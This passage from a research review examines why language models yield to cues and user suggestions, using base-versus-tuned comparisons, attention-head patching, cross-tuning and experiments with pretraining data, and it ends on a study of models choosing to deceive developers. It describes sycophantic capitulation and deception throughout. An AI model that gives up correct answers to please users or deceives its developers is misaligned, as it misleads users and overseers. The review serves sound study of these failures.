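Comparing a base model with the assistant tuned from it is fair only if both can handle the prompt format. Developers train assistants on conversations in a chat format, with special markers that show where each turn begins. A base model's training text may contain few of these markers, so putting a question between them can make its answers worse whether or not the prompt contains a cue.

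This problem led one research group to revise its conclusion within three months. In July 2026, the group reported testing five base models and their tuned versions with seven kinds of cue, each pointing to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 5,953 items, compared with 11 for its base model. In four of the five model families, the base model changed its answer on 0.2% to 4% as many items as the tuned one. The group attributed cue-following largely to alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

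These counts exaggerate the gap, because only a correct answer can flip and the base models gave fewer correct answers. The share of correct answers that flipped still differed widely, at 0.3% for Llama's base model and 47% for its tuned version. Qwen2.5 7B was the exception, because its base model flipped more often than its tuned version, at 54% compared with 24%.

In October, three members of the group proposed a different explanation. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) argue in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that pretraining creates the components that follow cues, and that later training changes when and how strongly a model uses them.

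### The same models in two formats

Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested six base models and their tuned versions in chat format and in plain text that ended with a marker for the answer. They used four kinds of cue: a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is B"), an invented earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example that answered the same question incorrectly. The table shows flip rates on questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue.

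| Model | Chat format, base → tuned | Items | Plain text, base → tuned | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% → 62% | 37 | 70% → 62% | 93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% → 37% | 51 | 71% → 25% | 207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 48% | 40 | 75% → 58% | 173 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 19% → 77% | 31 | 33% → 43% | 142 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% → 15% | 207 | 51% → 19% | 254 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20% → 15% | 88 | 25% → 8% | 294 |

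In chat format, tuning seems to make the first four models follow cues much more. But in that format their base versions answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly even without a cue. When a model can barely do the task, a low flip rate is little evidence that it resists cues. A model that answered "A" to every question, for example, would get some questions right and never flip. The two Qwen base models did better in chat format, which may be why Qwen was the exception in July.

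With plain-text prompts, tuning clearly lowered the flip rate in four models and made no reliable difference in Gemma 2 2B. It raised the rate in OLMo-2, but this increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored the models' written answers instead of their probabilities for each letter.

The comparison shows that the near-zero rates in chat format were not evidence that base models ignore cues. Plain text isn't neutral either, since developers train the tuned models on conversations, so the comparison doesn't prove that tuning protects a model from cues in ordinary use.

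Yao and colleagues also ran every checkpoint in both formats, but concluded that the chat template "neither creates nor removes the behavior". The disagreement is probably due to a small difference in method. Yao and colleagues began the assistant's turn with "Answer:", which gave a base model an obvious place to put a letter, whereas Gupta, Zhang and Jin describe adding an answer marker only in plain text. The problem may therefore come more from a prompt that doesn't lead into an answer than from the chat markers. Some of Yao and colleagues' smaller results depended on the format, including how much more influence a professor had than the user in the tuned Qwen2.5 and Mistral models.

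*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) found results consistent with the plain-text ones under a different kind of pressure, where models see other agents agree on a wrong answer. Base models in four families gave up correct answers in the same pattern as their tuned versions, and tuning partly reduced the problem.

### Finding the heads that carry a cue

If base models also follow cues, they may use the same internal parts as tuned models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads.

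Gupta, Zhang and Jin looked for the heads responsible for flips with a method called activation patching:

1. Give the model a question without a cue, and record each head's output at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.
2. Give it the same question with a cue that flips its answer.
3. During this second run, replace one head's output with the output recorded in the first run.
4. Check whether the correct answer returns.

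They ranked the heads by how many flips each one reversed, then patched the top eight together on flips they had mostly not used for the ranking. This reversed 92% of flips in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen2.5 14B, the effect was more spread out across heads, and the top eight reversed only 44%.

The four kinds of cue largely shared these heads. In the two models tested, when the researchers left one kind out when ranking the heads, the top eight still reversed 60% to 98% of the flips that kind caused. So a user's opinion and a mislabelled example seem to influence the answer through much the same heads.

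### Testing whether tuning built the heads

Patching a tuned model cannot show where its attention heads came from, so Gupta, Zhang and Jin copied weights from base models into tuned ones. They chose three heads that attend mainly to the letter of the cued option and three others that strongly affect the answer. For each head, they copied the weights that help determine which tokens it attends to and the weights that determine what information it passes on.

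If tuning had built cue-following into these weights, restoring their pre-tuning values should have reduced it. The researchers tested this on items where a cue changes a tuned model's answer. Tülu 3 8B's SFT checkpoint chose the cued option on 80% of these items before the weights were restored and on 81% to 82% afterward.

A copy that changes nothing might just be a weak intervention, so they also tried one they expected to work. Copying the first 12 layers of the SFT checkpoint into the base model raised how often it chose the cued option in chat format from 21% to 90%, and raised its accuracy without a cue from 3% to 72%. Copying weights can therefore change this behaviour, but in this case the model also became able to answer questions in chat format.

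The copied heads still received their inputs from the tuned model's other layers, and tuning could have changed those inputs. The test therefore rules out only that the difference between the base and tuned models lies in the copied weights.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* tests more directly whether heads in a base model carry the user's opinion or retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. It swaps the letters of the correct option and a wrong one without stating any opinion, so a model that knows the answer has a good reason to give a different letter. Heads that matter for this change as well as for flips retrieve answers in general, while heads that matter only for flips carry the opinion.

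In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion heads came before layer 17 and the retrieval heads from layer 17 onward. When the researchers repeated the search in the base model, its ten strongest opinion heads included seven of the tuned model's top ten, and its ten strongest retrieval heads included nine. Tuning hardly changed the effects of the retrieval heads, but the tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads each accounted for 11.6% of the shift toward the user's answer on average, compared with 5.1% for the same heads in the base model.

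This supports the view that pretraining creates a tendency and later training strengthens it, but it may overstate the strengthening. Choosing heads for their strength in the tuned model favours that model, although the same selection method produced no gap for the retrieval heads. The percentages are also shares of the total shift, so they show that a larger share of the cue's influence passes through these heads after tuning, but the total influence may not have grown.

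In the October results, the head that Gupta, Zhang and Jin identify as the most important of its kind in Llama is in layer 17, where answer retrieval begins. Part of the shared mechanism they describe may therefore be a general process for choosing among options, and they acknowledge a possible overlap with heads that select answer letters.

Models yield to different kinds of pushback through partly different heads. When a user objected and named another answer, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as for an opinion stated with the question, compared with four when the user only expressed doubt. Some of the heads specific to doubt seemed to suppress the model's original answer instead of promoting a new one. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that deference and capitulation to bare objections develop at different stages.

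Two models can also have the same heads but yield at different rates. Pandey (2026) reports in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that Meta's update from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 cut sycophancy tenfold while the heads involved remained.

### Two hundred examples without cues

If the base model already has the heads, something else must lead it to use them in chat format. Gupta, Zhang and Jin fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model for only 50 steps on about 200 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data. The examples were ordinary requests and replies, with no cues toward wrong answers.

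They tested the new models in chat format on 400 items where a cue flips the answer of Meta's tuned version. Across three random samples of training examples, the models chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of the items. Tülu 3's own SFT checkpoint, which had trained on 939,000 examples, chose it on 80%. Even training on 200 examples about computer code produced rates of 81% to 91%.

Patching showed that the new models used much the same heads. Patching the top eight heads from Meta's tuned model reversed 54% to 73% of the flips in the models trained on general examples and 37% to 58% in those trained on code. Patching random sets of heads reversed at most 4%.

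The comparison with full SFT has two weaknesses. First, the models from the small training runs were less accurate without a cue (48% to 54% correct, against 73% for the SFT checkpoint), and less accurate models are easier to sway. Second, the researchers chose the items because a tuned model flipped on them. To address the second weakness, they measured the cue effect, which is how much a cue raises the probability of the option it names, on 383 items picked without looking at any model's answers. The effect was 47 percentage points both after 200 examples and after full SFT.

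The researchers also tried to change the base model's behaviour on the same items without training, by placing eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before each question.

| Model and prompt | Correct without a cue | Cue effect | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 31 points | 77% |
| Base, chat format | 3% | 6 points | 0% (of 11 items) |
| Base, chat format, after eight exchanges | 25% | 14 points | 46% |
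| Base, same eight texts without chat roles | 14% | 4 points | 0% |
| Tülu 3 SFT, chat format | 56% | 47 points | 63% |

The exchanges made the base model follow cues when the exchanges appeared as chat turns, but not when the same texts appeared as a list of questions and answers. Accuracy also differed between these conditions, so the researchers compared them on the 41 items that the base model answered correctly in both. The model flipped on 19 of these items with the chat turns and on none with the list. The items came from only 11 questions, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

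The last row also shows why a single measure can mislead. The SFT model has a larger cue effect but a lower flip rate than the base model in plain text. Of the two measures, only the cue effect includes questions that a model cannot answer unaided.

These experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must learn from raters to follow suggestions. No rater compared any responses, and the examples never showed an assistant giving in to a cue. The models that wrote much of the SFT data could still have passed on some influence of preference training, but code examples seem unlikely to teach deference. The simpler explanation is that a little fine-tuning on assistant examples lets the base model answer questions in chat format, where it responds to cues as it already did.

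### What changes at the final stage

The last training stage for Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which involves no raters. Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared each DPO checkpoint with the final model trained from it, using several sets of cues and five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The cue effect rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and 11 of those rises remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

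The exception was Tülu 3 70B, where the effect did not change. The final stage had changed that model's weights 45 times less than the 8B model's, so the result is weak evidence about larger models in general. The models did not become reliably less confident on questions without a cue, so growing uncertainty does not explain the rises.

It is unclear why rewarding correct answers would make suggestions more influential. Yang and colleagues saw a similar unexplained rise in agreement with users' opinions at the end of OLMo-3's training. Raters' preferences do not explain a rise at a stage without raters, unless that stage amplifies an effect of the earlier DPO training.

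The effect also depends on how the developer tunes the model. Meta's own tuned model and the final Tülu 3 8B model start from the same base, but the cue effect was about 15 points lower in Meta's.

To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers swapped attention patterns between checkpoints. An attention pattern records how strongly each head draws on each earlier token. They gave the DPO and final checkpoints the same prompt and recorded the patterns in six middle layers. Then they ran each checkpoint again with the other's patterns in those layers, leaving all its weights unchanged. If s is the cue effect, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

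M = (s after the swap − s before the swap) / (s of the other checkpoint − s before the swap).

Suppose the cue effect is 30 points at the DPO checkpoint and 37 at the final one. If giving the DPO checkpoint the final checkpoint's patterns raises its effect to 35, that closes 5 points of the 7-point gap, so M is 5/7, or about 71%. For suggested answers, M was 72% or 73% in Tülu 3 8B and 61% or 62% in OLMo-2 7B, depending on which checkpoint received the patterns. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct.

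In Tülu 3, the six layers failed the first control test, which required them to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. Some random sets moved 63% to 74%. These sets all included layer 17, which contains the main head that passes the cue's effect on to the answer. The researchers then excluded that layer and tested 20 new random sets in each model, and none moved as much as 30%. The second result is convincing evidence of where most of the change takes effect, though the researchers had found layer 17's role using the same 57 items. They list 13 criteria, set in advance, that the results did not meet.

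### From bare suggestions to arguments and sources

The October results concern multiple-choice questions, and the mechanism matters less on open trivia questions. There, patching the heads reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma 2 2B, compared with at most 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 4 of 56 flips, one more than the best random set.

By contrast, *Tracing mechanisms* found that eight of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama were the same for open trivia questions as for multiple choice. The two results are compatible if an opinion enters the model through similar heads in both settings but the model produces its answer differently. Heads that select an answer letter would be of little use on open questions.

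In all these results, the model also answered immediately. When Tülu 3 8B reasoned before answering, its flip rate fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Thinking for longer seems to protect a model much more when it can work out the answer.

The cues are mostly bare suggestions, so the results are hard to apply to length, confidence and cited authority. One prompt began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option. Gemma 2 2B chose that option 71% of the time, compared with 14% without the cue. A suggestion with that disclaimer is hardly good evidence, so the heads may respond largely to the name of an option, whoever offers it.

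Many of the stage comparisons for confidence used hedged opinions, admissions of ignorance and random guesses. The researchers first tried stronger wordings, but two of the three strongest already flipped 98% to 100% of answers at both stages. The tests therefore showed that the final stage made models more responsive to weak suggestions, but not whether it also made them give more weight to a confident tone.

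One cue, a plausible-sounding case for the wrong option, was closer to a real argument. Its effect rose by 7 points at the final stage in Tülu 3 8B and by 5 in OLMo-2 7B. But the researchers did not vary the argument's length while keeping its reasons the same, and they did not run a comparable test with and without a citation.

Knowing that the heads come from pretraining also doesn't explain why pretraining produced them. The pretraining explanation requires that the model learned which cues go with correctness, but it might only have learned to reuse whatever the preceding text mentions, because that helps predict almost any document.

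### A checklist for comparing base and tuned models

A comparison of base and tuned models needs the same controls as any comparison of checkpoints, including matched leads and a bare mention of the option. It also needs these:

1. Test both models in chat format and in plain text, and begin the answer with the same marker, such as "Answer:", in both.
2. Report accuracy without the cue in each format. If a model can rarely answer correctly in a format, do not draw conclusions from its flip rate there.
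3. Have each model write out some of its answers, and check them against the probabilities of the letters. In Gupta, Zhang and Jin's plain-text tests, the two agreed on only 56% to 93% of prompts for base models.
4. Use wording that a base model can interpret. *Tracing mechanisms* replaced "I believe the answer is B" with "The answer is B", because a base model may not take "I" to mean the user, and used the same wording for the tuned model.
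5. When a cue adds words, include filler of the same length, as Gupta, Jindal and colleagues did in their tests of objections.
6. Include a cue that favours the correct answer. A model that ignores both good and bad advice has not learned to judge it.
7. When changing a model's internal parts, also change random parts of the same size, and include one intervention that should work.
8. Where possible, test two tuned models built on the same base, since one developer's recipe may not represent tuning in general.

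## Swapping base models and tuning data

A series of checkpoints covers only one base model and one set of tuning data. If the model starts relying on a cue during fine-tuning, the reliance may come from the data, or from something particular to that base model that the data brought out. Comparing two finished models from different developers doesn't separate these explanations, because the models usually differ in both base model and tuning data.

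*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores match the human tendency. On valid arguments, the base models OLMo-7B and T5-11B scored 0.04 and −0.03. After each developer's own instruction tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers exchanged the tuning data, OLMo's score stayed negative and T5's stayed slightly positive. The difference in tuning data therefore doesn't explain the opposite signs, although comparing only the original tuned models would suggest that it does.

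The base models' near-zero bias scores are also weak evidence that they had no bias, because they got only 28.6% and 23.0% of four-option exam questions right, about the same as guessing.

An exchange of this kind has four cells. Call the base models A and B and the data sets 1 and 2, and let A1 be the reliance of model A after tuning on data set 1. Then

base effect = ½[(A1 + A2) − (B1 + B2)],

data effect = ½[(A1 + B1) − (A2 + B2)],

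interaction = (A1 − A2) − (B1 − B2).

Suppose a citation's effect is 3 in A1, 2 in A2, 1.5 in B1 and 0.5 in B2 (invented figures), where the letter identifies the base model and the number identifies the tuning data. Switching from base A to base B lowers the effect by 1.5, and switching from data 1 to data 2 lowers it by 1. Someone who had only the two developers' own models, A1 and B2, would see a difference of 2.5 but couldn't tell how much came from the base model and how much from the data. The interaction is zero because changing the data makes the same difference to both base models.

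### Thirty-two cognitive biases

Itzhak and colleagues call this method cross-tuning. They tuned both base models on Tulu-2, which consists of conversations between users and assistants, and on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. This gave 12 models, which they scored on 32 cognitive biases.

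Most of the tests compare a neutral prompt with one that contains an irrelevant influence. For example, a model chooses what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first being asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The researchers listed each model's 32 scores and measured how far apart the lists were.

To find out whether the models grouped by base or by data, they used the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its own group, and b its average distance from the models in the other group. Then

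s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score for a grouping is the average of s over all the models. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, 0 when models are equally close to both groups, and negative when they are closer to the other group.

Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by tuning data gave 0.028, and random groupings averaged 0.014. Only the grouping by base model did better than 95% of random relabellings. In a more detailed analysis using scores for thousands of individual scenarios, both groupings did better than 95% of random relabellings, but grouping by base model still scored higher (0.066 against 0.034).

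Even 0.104 is a low score. The published average distances imply that two models with the same base and different data were only about 7% closer than two models with the same data and different bases. The base model therefore mattered more on average, but the groups overlapped a good deal, and the results for single biases varied widely:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
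|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Bandwagon effect | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Belief bias and the framing effect (reacting to how a choice is worded) depended almost entirely on the base model. Tuning on Tulu-2 produced a stronger halo effect (judging everything else better because of one good trait) than tuning on Flan did in OLMo, but a weaker one in T5. Some interactions like this will appear by chance among 32 biases, although this one is large compared with the variation between seeds.

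Of the 32 biases, the bandwagon effect (adopting a view because others hold it) is the closest to deference, and its scores did not group clearly by base model or tuning data. The three T5 models tuned on Tulu-2 scored 0.02, 0.10 and 0.31, so random variation between runs could account for all the differences in the bandwagon scores.

The experiment may also understate the effect of tuning data. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Fully tuned T5 had a belief bias of 0.50, but the version they tuned on the reduced Flan reached only 0.10. If their tuning changed the models less than ordinary tuning would, the experiment overstates how much the base model matters in practice.

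A second comparison partly answers this objection. Six models that other teams had fully tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also grouped more by base model (0.096) than by tuning data (0.014). But this brings the total to only four base models, and base models can differ in more than their pretraining text. OLMo and T5, for example, also differ in architecture and size. None of the comparisons isolates preference training, and none of the 32 biases is a preference for length, expressed confidence or cited authority.

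### What reward models inherit

RLHF complicates any swap because the reward model also starts as a pretrained model. Christian and colleagues followed up their comparison of "Love" and "Freedom" by testing ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question. They used psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "ability", and about communion, such as "family" and "friendship". When the question was about the best thing ever, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

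The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning.

To see whether preference data could remove the gap, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical settings. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or 13,000 to 106,000 from Unified Feedback. With Skywork, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The source of the data made little difference, but the quantity mattered, and closing most of the gap took around 100,000 comparisons.

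Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's, and their gap with the Llama-based models persisted at the largest quantity of preference data tested. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, though the developer's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

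Base models also affect how reward models score ordinary answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model or its relatives, whether the reward models were trained on Tülu's preference data or Skywork's. Training on Tülu's data also increased the preference for Tülu's answers.

If reward models inherit a preference for length in the same way, the pretraining and preference-training explanations become hard to separate. Reinforcement learning would pass the preference on to the assistant, so the assistant's reliance on length would rise across checkpoints during preference training even though the preference came from pretraining. An audit of the raters' choices would find nothing wrong.

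A swap experiment on RLHF can change the assistant's base model, the reward model's base model or the preference data. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so only the assistant's base model and the preference data can be swapped.

### Experiments that fill some of the cells

Nobody seems to have published a full swap for length, confidence or cited authority. Huang and Cai compare their work with seven related studies and list only the one by Itzhak and colleagues as cross-tuning. However, several experiments carry out part of the design.

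The closest evidence on length comes from *Helping or Herding?* (2023), in which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five T5 models that differed only in random seed, then made reward models from each for three tasks. Training a summariser to score well on the reward models for summary quality made its summaries longer, about twice as long when it was trained on the five models' average score. Training it on the reward models for factual accuracy made its summaries shorter. Both changes occurred with all five pretrained models, so the direction depended on what the reward models had learned to reward, not on the pretraining run.

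But all five models had been pretrained on samples of the same corpus, so the experiment could not show how different pretraining text would affect them. The pretraining run may still have influenced how much the reward models favored lists. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to about half with three of the five reward models. In the preference data, only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists.

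Fein and colleagues' results for five reward models, described earlier, include three of the four cells for length. The reward models' accuracy fell when the correct mathematics solution was verbose instead of concise, by these amounts:

| Developer of the reward model | Llama base | Qwen base |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 7.5 points | 13.9 points |
| AllenAI | 25.0 points | Not tested |

Changing the developer moved the penalty by 17.5 points, while changing the base model moved it by 6.4. This suggests that the preference data mattered more, but the developers' training methods may also differ, and nobody can calculate the interaction without the fourth combination of developer and base model.

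Blank and colleagues measured capitulation for three of the four combinations of model and preference data. Two are the results described earlier, in which DPO on each model's own preference data raised capitulation in OLMo-3 and lowered it in Tülu 3. For the third, they trained Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint on OLMo-3's preference data, which more than doubled its capitulation rate. The choice of data therefore changed Tülu 3's rate by at least 15 points. The missing combination is OLMo-3 trained on Tülu 3's original preference data. The models also differed in their SFT data, so even results for all four combinations would not isolate the effect of pretraining.

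By contrast, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tested every combination of their base models and preference datasets, but for a different behaviour. They asked models how a speaker would describe, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight the answers gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using both DPO and reinforcement learning.

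UltraFeedback moved both models toward informativeness, and HH-RLHF moved them toward kindness. Neither collection made the two models alike, and the choice of starting model had the more lasting effect. However, developers had already post-trained both starting models, so that effect may come partly from earlier preference data. In the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers used the same reward model to score answers for both collections, which limited how much the choice of collection could matter.

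### The missing experiment

A full swap for one cue could work as follows:

1. Choose two base models with public pretraining text, and estimate the cue's ecological validity in each corpus. OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 would qualify, but Yang and colleagues note that the pretraining text of Tülu 3's Llama base is not public. Where possible, start from checkpoints saved before any assistant-style text entered training.
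2. Fine-tune both on the same SFT examples, in which the cue is equally common in better and worse answers.
3. Write pairs of responses that differ only in the cue, such as two replies about the grandmother's piano with and without the sentence about Margaret Hollis. Make one preference set in which the reply with the cue always wins and another in which it always loses.
4. Train each model on each set by DPO, with the same settings and several seeds.
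5. Measure writing, judging and yielding separately, at the SFT checkpoint and in all four cells.

The number of training runs is the most important sample size, because testing more questions does not reduce the variation between runs. If runs within a cell vary with a standard deviation of σ and each cell has n runs, the standard error is σ/√n for the base and data effects and 2σ/√n for the interaction. With σ = 0.3 in log-odds (an invented figure) and three runs per cell, the experiment could reliably detect a base or data effect of about 0.5, but only an interaction of about 1. Detecting an interaction of 0.5 would take about twelve runs per cell. Covering all three cues would take 36 runs at three per cell, or 144 at twelve per cell.

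The explanations predict different results:

| Source of the reliance | Difference between base models | Difference between preference sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Large, with more reliance where the cue has higher validity | Small |
| Preference training | Small | Large, and similar for both base models |
| SFT | Small, with reliance already present at both SFT checkpoints | Small |
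| Pretraining disposition, strengthened later | Present before preference training | Larger for the base model that already relied more on the cue |

The partial swaps support the second row for length, at least in writing and scoring. Confidence seems more likely to fit the last row, because base models already respond more to "I'm quite sure" than to "might", and recent reward models strongly favour direct answers.

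Testing whether a model defers to authority requires an additional pair of preference sets, because learning to cite an authority such as Hollis may not change how a model responds when a user cites her. The prompts in both sets should contain an authority's wrong claim, and the preferred response should accept the claim in one set and correct it in the other.

The design is biased toward the preference explanation. Swapping components reveals only the effects of differences between them, and researchers can make two preference sets as different as they like, while public base models have mostly learned from similar web text. If citations are equally good evidence in both pretraining corpora, the measured effect of the base model will be close to zero even if both models learned to rely on citations during pretraining. This is a realistic concern because Yao and colleagues found that base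 models from different developers already responded to sources in much the same way. A fairer test would vary the pretraining text as deliberately as the preference data.

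## Changing pretraining and instruction data

If a model learned to trust long, confident or well-sourced text from its pretraining data, changing that data might reduce this trust. A developer could add text whose style is a poor guide to its correctness, label each document with its source, filter web text by a different standard, or add documents that show someone handling a weak but impressive argument well. Nobody appears to have measured how any of these changes affects a finished assistant's reliance on length, confidence or citations, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

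### Breaking the correlation

Using a cue helps a model only while the cue predicts something. In the earlier invented example, 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones carry a citation. If the corpus has 200 of each, adding 100 correct answers without citations would lower the cited share of correct answers to 120 out of 300, or 40%. That matches the share for wrong answers, so a citation would no longer predict whether an answer is correct. But the developer would have to write a quarter as much text as the corpus already held. Adding 40 uncited correct answers and 40 cited wrong ones would have the same effect and require only a fifth as much text as the corpus held, but half of the new text would be false. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, a fifth is more than a trillion tokens.

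Far less data might be enough if it comes late in training. Li, Cao and colleagues reversed a model's preference for newspaper style by fine-tuning it on a small set of invented biographies. They tested only facts about invented people, though, so the new preference may not extend to other subjects.

The added texts should also give different answers to the same questions, since a cue can predict correctness across topics without helping to choose between two answers to one question. A useful pair would be a short, plain, correct answer and a long, confident, wrong one with references. Including wrong answers is risky because models can learn false claims as fact from plausible documents, even when the documents open with a disclaimer. Writing the pairs about fictional places and people would limit the damage.

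### Labelling the source

In the earlier example of careful and careless sources, formal texts are right more often across the whole corpus but not within either group. If a model is told which group a text came from, the text's style therefore gives no further information about whether it is right. Adding source labels could weaken the training pressure to rely on formal style without changing any of the text.

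In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A model trained without the domains averaged 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. They trained each model only once, but found the gain at four model sizes and with three corpora. Adding the domains takes almost no extra work, because many web corpora already record where each page came from.

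Replacing every domain with a random string worked just as well. The labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together, so a developer would not have to decide which sources are reliable. This is an advantage because reliability ratings are open to dispute, as *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) points out.

Results for other labels are mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and topics did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) then found that sufficiently fine-grained quality scores helped as much as addresses. Quality scores are riskier here, because the classifier that produces them may itself be scoring style.

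None of these experiments measured how far the models trusted a source or a style. Users' prompts rarely come with a label, so a model trained with labels may go back to guessing the source from the writing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) gives some reason to expect less guessing. In its experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden features of a text from a short prompt, though not from a long one. The paper treats this as a drawback, and it usually is, but a model that infers less from a few polished sentences might also be less influenced by their polish.

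The label could also become a new authority cue. Gao and colleagues' model scored 7.3 points higher on one test of common sense when a trivia site's domain came before the question than when the domain was 4chan's, an anonymous forum. Made-up domains helped too. Anyone who can write a prompt can include a respectable domain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that a model absorbed false definitions when they carried a tag that usually marked true ones.

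### What quality filters select

Most developers already shape the style of their corpora, because they filter the web for quality. A common filter is a small classifier trained to tell a reference collection of good documents from ordinary web pages, and the developer keeps the pages that score highest. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives document x a score s(x) for which

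log [s(x) / (1 − s(x))] = log [p_ref(x) / p_web(x)],

where p_ref and p_web are the document's probabilities under the reference collection and the web sample. This has the same form as the likelihood ratio for a cue, with "comes from the reference collection" in place of "is correct". If 60% of reference documents and 20% of web pages cite sources (invented figures), a citation by itself adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to a page's log-odds, whether or not cited claims are more often true.

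Whether a quality filter favors longer or shorter text depends on its reference texts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which used Wikipedia, books and popular web articles as references, and applied it to 10,000 opinion pieces from American high-school newspapers. With topic held fixed, doubling an article's length raised its quality score by 9 percentage points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. The scores did not correspond to ratings of how factual news sources were.

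Nait Saada and colleagues found the opposite preference in a filter whose reference collection, OpenOrca, contains shorter texts than the web sample. The filter gave short documents higher scores, and this preference disappeared only when they trained the classifier on web pages similar in length to the reference texts. A different reference collection produced no such preference. Matching lengths takes little compute because only the classifier has to be retrained.

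Style is harder to match. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. Average scores rose under all three filters, in one case from 1.17 to 1.60 on a scale of 0 to 5. Depending on the filter, about 5 to 7% of pages passed a standard threshold only after the rewrite. Part of the problem may be that the filters were trained on labels from language models. On 100 pages chosen because the rewrite had changed their scores most, student annotators gave scores 0.77 lower on average than a language model did.

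Such filters could teach models to distrust formal text. Suppose a web sample has 500 accurate and 500 inaccurate documents, 60% of the accurate ones and 40% of the inaccurate ones are formal, and a filter removes only the informal, inaccurate documents. Every remaining informal document is accurate, but only 60% of the formal ones are, so formality is now a sign of error. A filter that kept only formal text would leave the model no informal text to compare it with. A developer therefore has to measure how well each cue predicts accuracy in the text that remains after filtering. None of these three studies did this, tested whether models trained on the remaining text relied more on style, or tested citations separately.

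Changing a filter may also reduce performance. Nait Saada and colleagues confirm that training on the highest-scoring pages generally improves results on school science questions, whatever the score measures.

### Documents that show careful reading

A developer can also add examples of the desired skill instead of removing a correlation. For example, a document might describe someone reading the longer reply about the grandmother's piano. The reader notices that its claims of certainty add no reason, searches for Margaret Hollis and finds nobody, and still decides to give the piano away because the original reason holds. To predict such documents, a model has to learn what a careful reader does next. It could have learned to defer to ethicists through the same kind of imitation, from advice forums.

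The closest evidence is about whether models choose harmful actions, rather than whether they rely on length, confidence or cited authority. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether training on text about AI affects how models behave. They asked the models what an AI assistant would do in a given situation, with a choice between one acceptable action and one harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. In two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs in such situations.

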